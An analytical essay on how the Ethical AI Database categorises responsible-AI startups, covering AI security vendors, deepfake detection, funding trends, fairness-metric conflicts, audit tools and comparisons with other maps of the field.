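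Other products work while the model is in use. HiddenLayer sells software that monitors a model's inputs and outputs and can alert the owner or mislead the attacker. Lakera runs an online game, Gandalf, in which players try to trick a chatbot, and uses their attempts to update its product. According to Fortune (2024), Lakera's customers can also stop a chatbot from discussing competitors. This control is useful, but a chatbot can mention a competitor without having been attacked, so the category's boundary is loose in practice.

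A listing also has marketing value. In its announcement, Adversa AI says that EAIDB credited the company with strong proprietary technology for testing and securing AI. Raghunathan's 2023 chapter uses nearly the same words, but to describe a group of unnamed companies.

### Where deepfake detection went

Deepfake detection has no obvious place among the eight categories. EAIDB's definition of AI Security excludes Sentinel, because its product protects customers from AI-generated fakes rather than from attacks on their own AI systems. Alternative ML is also a poor fit, since a detector can be an ordinary neural network. Model and Platform Builders is the most likely category because building a detector means building a model, but almost every other AI product would qualify on that basis.

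A deepfake detector solves a problem with AI and also solves one of the problems of AI, so EAIDB's distinction between the two does not settle the matter either. The detector belongs in the database more than a pay-benchmarking company like Pave does, but it is harder to categorise.

Some toxic-content detectors could fit under AI Security. Creandum, an investment firm with its own map of the market, notes that Lakera checks for harmful content as well as attacks, so a detector that screens a chatbot's answers could belong there, but not one that screens posts written by people.

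A category for trust and safety, which means protecting people from harmful content and abuse online, would cover both technologies. New Market Pitch's startup ranking, *AI Safety*, has such a category and puts Cinder, which works against AI-generated abuse, near the top of it.

### How the 2023 expectations turned out

Raghunathan compared generative AI in 2023 to cryptocurrency and Web3 (the project of rebuilding internet services on blockchains), which had both attracted more excitement than use. He also wrote that causal AI was growing much faster than generative AI, though he conceded that its market was much smaller. Comparing their growth rates is misleading even if his figures were right, because a small market can grow quickly without becoming important. For example, a market that grows from $10 million to $20 million has grown by 100%, while one that grows from $10 billion to $13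 billion has grown by only 30% but added 300 times as much money.

By March 2025, EAIDB's own coverage had changed. Its newsletter, *(the nano)* (2025), is almost entirely about products for generative AI and doesn't mention causal AI. It reports a $40 million funding round for Bria AI, which sells an image generator trained on licensed data. It also covers Flower Labs, which is known for its federated learning software, but the product it describes runs language models, so this company was also following the generative AI market.

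Generative AI clearly did not fade as Web3 did. Causal AI's progress is harder to judge, because one newsletter isn't enough evidence that customers lost interest, and it is unclear how causaLens and UMNAI later fared. In 2022, the research firm Gartner expected causal AI to reach peak adoption in two to five years, or by 2027 at the latest.

Raghunathan also wrote that the excitement over generative AI hadn't helped dealmaking. But Benaich (2023) found in *State of AI Report 2023* that generative AI was attracting capital while the wider startup market slowed. Raghunathan may have been referring to responsible-AI startups, and the number of funding rounds in EAIDB was about the same as the year before.

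His judgement about security has held up better. HiddenLayer raised $50 million in September 2023, and later figures suggest investors stayed interested. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) puts funding for AI safety startups at about $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025, a rise of 70%, with much of the money going to a few large companies. The publisher sells market reports, so it benefits from making the market look active.

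New Market Pitch's *What are the latest funding news in the AI governance market?* (2026) lists seven funding rounds between 25 November 2025 and 10 April 2026, totalling $146.5 million. Three companies it describes as selling security (WitnessAI, JetStream Security and Lumia) raised $110 million (75%) of that. But it also describes all three as governance companies, so the figures can't show whether investors prefer EAIDB's AI Security category to its GRC category.

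Raghunathan thought investors liked security because it was the easiest category to understand. Berthoty (2025), in *AI Security Market Report*, partly disagrees, describing a venture-funded "marketing frenzy" that left people confused about what the products were for. The need for security may be easier to understand than the products themselves.

Larger companies have also been combining the categories. Avasant's *Responsible AI Platforms 2026 RadarView™* (2026) reports that providers of responsible-AI platforms are buying companies in security, compliance and observability. In a similar deal, CrowdStrike, a security company, plans to buy Fiddler, a monitoring company. If these deals continue, fewer companies will belong in only one of EAIDB's categories.

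### Five ways of sorting companies

Overlap was already a problem with the original categories. EAIDB kept KOSA AI and 2021.AI in one category each, based on their core function. But Mind Foundry, which builds AI for insurance and defence, reported that it was listed in EAIDB's landscape under both the targeted category and ModelOps, so EAIDB either had no firm rule or made exceptions.

The eight categories make overlap more likely because they sort companies by at least five different principles. The newsletter's description of Confident AI, a startup that raised $2.2 million in seed funding, shows this overlap. Confident AI develops the open-source libraries DeepEval, which tests the quality of AI systems, and DeepTeam, which simulates attacks on them.

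| Principle | Categories | Does Confident AI fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the system's life | Data for AI; MLOps and ModelOps; AI GRC | Yes, MLOps and ModelOps, through DeepEval |
| Technique | Alternative ML | No |
| Threat | AI Security | Yes, through DeepTeam |
| Business form | Consulting | No, it develops software |
| Licence | Open Source | Yes, through both libraries |

The Model and Platform Builders category groups companies by what they build rather than by any of these principles. Confident AI might belong there too if a set of testing tools counts as a platform.

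Each of the three answers is reasonable, and an investor looking for security startups would want to find Confident AI under AI Security. But the choice affects how many companies each category contains. Suppose 20 startups sell MLOps tools and 8 of them publish their code. If EAIDB lists each startup once, by function, it will count 20 in MLOps and none of these 8 in Open Source. If it sorts them by licence first, it will count 12 in MLOps and 8 in Open Source. If it lists the 8 in both categories, it will count 20 and 8, a total of 28 for 20 companies.

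Classifying companies by a single principle would reduce the overlap between categories but not remove it. MMC's three groups, listed in Civic Tech Field Guide, all concern what a product is supposed to ensure, but Confident AI would still fit under both quality and security. EAIDB could instead record stage, technique, threat, business form and licence separately for each company. Confident AI would then have one entry, and readers could search for open-source companies without removing them from the count of MLOps companies.

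## What the categories assume about ethical AI work

All of EAIDB's categories, old and new, sort things an organisation can buy or download. That suits an investor looking for startups, but anyone who reads the database as a map of ethical AI work, or its growth as evidence that AI is becoming more ethical, is making a bigger assumption.

### The reasoning behind the categories

Raghunathan doesn't set out a full argument for the classification, but his articles suggest one like this:

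1. The harms of AI arise at identifiable stages of a system's life, such as preparing the data or running the model.
2. At each stage, a product or service can reduce the harm.
3. Businesses will buy these products and services.
4. Growth in the number of startups that sell them is therefore a sign of progress.

This is a reconstruction, and Raghunathan might not accept every step, but it fits his idea of an "ethics stack", a set of purchased products that together cover data, models and governance. The market study on the Benhamou Global Ventures site gives the example of a company that uses Gretel for privacy and synthetic data, Akira to manage its models and check them for bias, and Saidot for governance and to track model versions. Raghunathan expected ordinary technology stacks to turn into ethics stacks quickly, and he titled his chapter in EAIGG's 2023 report "Building the Ethics Stack".

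A stack works best if its products catch different problems. Suppose each of the three independently catches half of the problems in a system. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the problems get past all of them. But if all three check only the lender's approval ratio, they miss the same problems and 50% get through. A company could fill every place in the stack and gain little from the second and third products.

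### Flock Safety and harms outside the lifecycle

Many harms start at a particular stage. The lender's prejudices entered its model through the training data, so a data company could look for them there. But some harms come from what a system is for or who uses it.

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, along with software that reads their number plates and lets police forces search each other's records. The 2022 market study names it among niche companies with "very interesting use cases for responsible AI design", without explaining what makes the design responsible. One possible reason is that identifying cars avoids the racial errors of facial recognition.

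In May 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that local police in the United States had searched Flock's network on behalf of immigration authorities. It also reported that a Texas officer had used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff's office said it was worried about her safety. Flock generally responds to such criticism by saying that its customers own their data and decide who to share it with. In August 2025, the company said it had paused pilot programmes with federal agencies.

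Neither case depends on biased data or a drifting model. If Flock's software read every plate correctly, it would be even better at tracking people. An ethics stack could improve the software's accuracy and record each search, which would help an investigator find misuse afterwards. But it would not settle whether a town should have the cameras or which searches its police should run.

Certification schemes also give less coverage to the early stages of AI development. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as of 17 July 2025. Of its 938 tools, 24 were trust or quality marks, which label a system as trustworthy if it meets certain criteria. Most applied to testing a finished system or monitoring it in use, and far fewer covered planning and design. EAIDB covers the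 early stages better because it has a whole category for data. But none of its categories is about deciding what a system should be for, although a consultant could advise on that.

### Conflicting measures and missing context

Raghunathan himself gives two reasons to doubt that a product can always reduce the harm. The first is that measures of fairness often conflict. Suppose 60 of the lender's 100 applicants from group A would repay a loan, and 42 of the 100 from group B. A perfect model would approve only those people. It would satisfy equal opportunity, which requires that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in every group. But its approval ratio would be 0.70, so it would fail demographic parity. To approve 60 people from group B, the lender would have to include 18 who would default. Software can report both results, but the lender has to decide which measure matters.

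The other is social context, which Raghunathan called "a ridiculously hard problem to automate". In his example, a platform would have to know that US crime statistics are skewed against racial minorities before it could judge the bias in criminal-justice data. The example is now dated, because a current language model can explain that skew. Local knowledge is harder to supply. If loan officers at one branch discouraged some people from applying, they would not appear in the lender's table, and a model could not learn about them from it. The market study says that consultants can account for context in a way that platforms "will always struggle with".

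Customers may also misuse the measures they have. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews published between 2021 and 2025 repeatedly found that people who wanted to use fairness tools didn't understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. In one study from 2023, many practitioners ran every measure a toolkit offered, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

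### Ethics as technical work

A product also affects what its users regard as an ethical problem. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied this in AI ethics toolkits, which they defined broadly to include code, checklists, cards and guides. They searched for toolkits in May and June 2021 as a practitioner might, found 57 candidates and chose 27 that varied in form and audience. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. The researchers read each toolkit to see how it described ethics, who was supposed to use it and what work those users were expected to do.

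Many toolkits called for a wide range of people to take part, including those an AI system might harm, but gave little guidance on how to find or involve them. Most of the practical support was for developers and data scientists. The toolkits also tended to assume that an employee who noticed a problem could get it fixed, but a manager with a launch date to meet may overrule the employee. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, offered resources for organising at work.

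The sample was not meant to be representative, and Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' content rather than how people used them. Most were free resources from large companies, so the results don't transfer directly to startups. A closer case in the sample is a guide from Integrate AI, EAIDB's example of a federated learning company. In it, the company tells businesses that fairness and transparency are good for business. Raghunathan made much the same point about specialists. That may be realistic advice, but it gives a company no reason to fix a problem when the fix loses money.

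EAIDB is also broader than the toolkits, since it lists consultants, companies that have people check data, and platforms that bring affected groups into a decision. In *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, Hollanek draws on earlier reviews to argue that most toolkits have a reductionist conception of ethics, but this criticism applies better to a bias monitor than to a law firm.

Practice has changed since 2021 as well. Before 2022, according to Deng and colleagues, few practitioners knew the open-source fairness toolkits. Studies since 2023 describe people using them routinely and adapting them, and staff without technical backgrounds increasingly help to test for fairness. This supports Raghunathan's view that tools can spread good practice. It doesn't show that the tools reduce harm, because 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. (Five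 of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created one of the toolkits.)

### Who pays for audit tools

Raghunathan found demand limited in 2022 but expected a boom in the mid-to-late 2020s, like the earlier ones in cybersecurity and privacy. The potential market is large. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Forrester, 78% of people who make decisions about AI said their organisation already used it.

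A company can buy a responsible-AI tool without using it well. More than 120 of the papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract for daily work. Some practitioners had time for only a superficial check for bias, but a vendor would still count each of their employers as a customer.

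The market may also favour some kinds of tools over others. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
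|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards | Choose principles, rules and checklists | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results | 2 |
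| Advocacy | Campaign for changes after an audit | 13 |

The counts add up to 412, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage, and another list in the study gives slightly higher figures. Of the 412 entries, 73% concern standards or performance analysis. Auditors had far fewer tools for finding harms or getting anyone to act on the results.

Access to data was one of the auditors' most common problems. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," one auditor said. Businesses had built 75% of the transparency tools, which let the company under audit control what an outsider sees, but only 19% of the data collection tools, which don't need its permission. This is probably because companies will pay for tools that help them examine their own models, but not for tools that help journalists do so against their wishes. EAIDB's startups mostly sell to the organisations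 that build or use AI, so they also have an incentive to build the tools those organisations want.

The study is limited as evidence about the market because it covers only tools found through English-language searches and added by September 2023, most of them free. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) still relies on its findings, but cites the interviews rather than repeating them. Deng and colleagues offer newer support, since the studies they reviewed still found that tools focus on a model's outputs and neglect earlier work such as labelling data.

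### Startup growth and AI incidents

Even if businesses buy the products and use them well, growth in the number of startups doesn't necessarily mean that AI is doing less harm. Raghunathan thought "real case studies of AI gone wrong" would help drive demand. If he was right, the number of startups could rise because AI was causing more harm, just as sales of burglar alarms can rise with burglaries.

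The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This 55% increase doesn't show that the startups failed. If AI use had doubled over the same period, an unchanged rate of harm would have produced 466 incidents, so 362 would mean the rate had fallen by 22%. Better reporting could also raise the count.

### Eightfold AI and certification

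Eightfold AI sells software that matches job applicants with vacancies and ranks them. In October 2022, Raghunathan named it and Pave as companies that had kept their place in the market after the boom in fair-hiring startups.

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California in January 2026. They argue that its profiles and scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that gives people rights over their credit files. If they are right, applicants should be able to see what Eightfold holds about them and correct mistakes. Eightfold replied that it uses data that candidates deliberately share or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media.

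The suit is about access to information rather than bias. If Eightfold's software recommended every group at the same rate, the two applicants would still have the same complaint. A product can meet one ethical standard while people reasonably dispute whether it meets another. A buyer can't tell which standard somebody checked from a place in a category for fair hiring.

An EAIDB category only describes what a company sells. A useful certificate would name the product version, the use it covers, the standard the product met and the independent body that tested it. It would also expire, because models and their data change. Impact Entrepreneur's *Harnessing AI for Social Impact* calls EAIDB the only publicly available "vetted" database of its kind. That is fair if vetting means checking that a startup belongs in the database, but a hurried buyer could easily take the word to mean more.

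*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-matching software, points out that meeting a formal audit standard does not necessarily make anyone accountable. It also warns about rules that let companies decide which technologies the rules cover, since a company could exclude a hiring system that may be biased.

Both Flock and Eightfold had raised money beyond Series C by 2022, so EAIDB's later entry rule would exclude them. A smaller startup with the same product could still qualify.

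### What other maps include

Other maps of the field start from different units, which affects what a reader can learn from them.

IAPP's vendor report covers only companies with a comprehensive AI governance service. It leaves out single-purpose tools for testing models or checking data, which make up much of EAIDB. Forrester defines responsible-AI solutions as software, which would exclude EAIDB's Consulting category.

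The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists tools instead of companies, and anyone can submit one. In November 2026, its new entries included security software from Nvidia and a beginner's program that calculates approval rates from a spreadsheet. The OECD says it has not vetted or endorsed any of them. Papademas and colleagues found few security tools in the catalogue in 2025, but several entries from autumn 2026 test or protect AI agents, so that gap may be closing.

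*AI Civil Society Database*, by Bernholz and Blake at Stanford, collects organisations that claim to research or develop tools for safe, responsible or ethical AI. They did most of the work between July and November 2023, using websites and news articles. They wanted to test whether a small, closely connected group of people stood behind hundreds of new organisations. Nobody appears to have asked this about the companies in EAIDB, though the investments of EAIDB's partners make it a reasonable question.

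| Map | What it lists | How it sorts the entries |
|---|---|---|
| EAIDB | Mainly startups, with some open-source projects | Eight categories |
| MMC, according to Civic Tech Field Guide | About 125 companies | Governance, quality, and security and privacy |
| IAPP | Comprehensive governance vendors | Policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting |
| OECD | Tools from any source | Technical, procedural or educational, with tags for aims and stages |
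| Bernholz and Blake | Organisations that claim to work on safe or ethical AI | By organisation, with attention to shared founders, funders and staff |

An investor would probably learn more from EAIDB or MMC, and a company that wants a free checklist would do better with the OECD. Stanford's database is the most relevant for somebody asking who influences the debate about AI.

### Work outside the startup market

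A database of startups can reasonably leave out everything that isn't a startup. The omissions matter only when somebody uses the database to judge how much ethical AI work is going on.

Non-profits are the clearest example of ethical AI work that EAIDB can miss, although some enter through the Open Source category. Ojewale and colleagues found that non-profits contributed especially to tools for discovering harms and collecting data. Others test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR and Irregular among the outside assessors of the most advanced systems. EAIDB could list Irregular, a startup, under AI Security but miss METR, a non-profit, even when the two do similar work. The same study finds that public reporting on these assessments is inconsistent, which more startups would not necessarily fix.

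Governments also evaluate AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested facial recognition algorithms that companies submit. A test like this could check at least the accuracy claims of a company such as AlgoFace.

Companies' own staff probably do much of the daily work on ethical AI. According to Deng and colleagues, some companies now have dedicated procedures for fairness testing and specialist jobs in responsible AI, though the teams are often severely understaffed. EAIDB would not record a bank hiring ten people to test its models, but it could record a new company if those people left to found a startup, even if the bank's models then got less scrutiny.

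Workers can also change how companies build and use AI. Engineers may refuse a project together, or a union may bargain over software that sets its members' shifts. The people who label training data often have few ways to object to instructions they think are biased, and a tool that checks finished labels doesn't help them do so. Some products do serve workers. Ojewale and colleagues mention Para, an app that helps gig drivers avoid bad offers from an algorithm.

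Sometimes the most effective measure is not to deploy a system. If the lender decided that its model was too unfair to use, it would not need a monitoring company, which earns money only while there is a model to monitor. A consultant could still charge for advising the lender not to use the model. But the decision would not appear in any count of products or startups, and the lender might never announce it.

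### Concentration in North America and Europe

Raghunathan criticised where the companies in EAIDB were based. In 2022, he wrote that most companies that prepare data for AI were in North America and Europe, with little or no representation from Africa or South America. He worried about the effect on the data, particularly images of faces, because no automated method could ensure that a dataset represented different cultures well.

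It is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from where the companies are and how much from where people look for them. Ojewale and colleagues tried a few searches on non-English search engines and found no additional tools, but thought more probably existed. Their 27 interviews were all in North America or Europe. Only nine of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from Asia.

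The OECD's open submissions suggest that some of the missing work exists and can be found. Entries from autumn 2026 include a checklist for companies subject to Qatar's data-protection law and software for keeping records under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

A wider search might also change the categories. One study in Deng and colleagues' review compared practitioners in the United States and China in 2023. The Americans worried that large datasets would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that AI would reduce income differences between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this optimism as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI, but it could also reflect a different view of which inequalities matter most. EAIDB's Data for AI category includes tools that compare racial groups, and a database started in China might have included more tools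 that compare regions.
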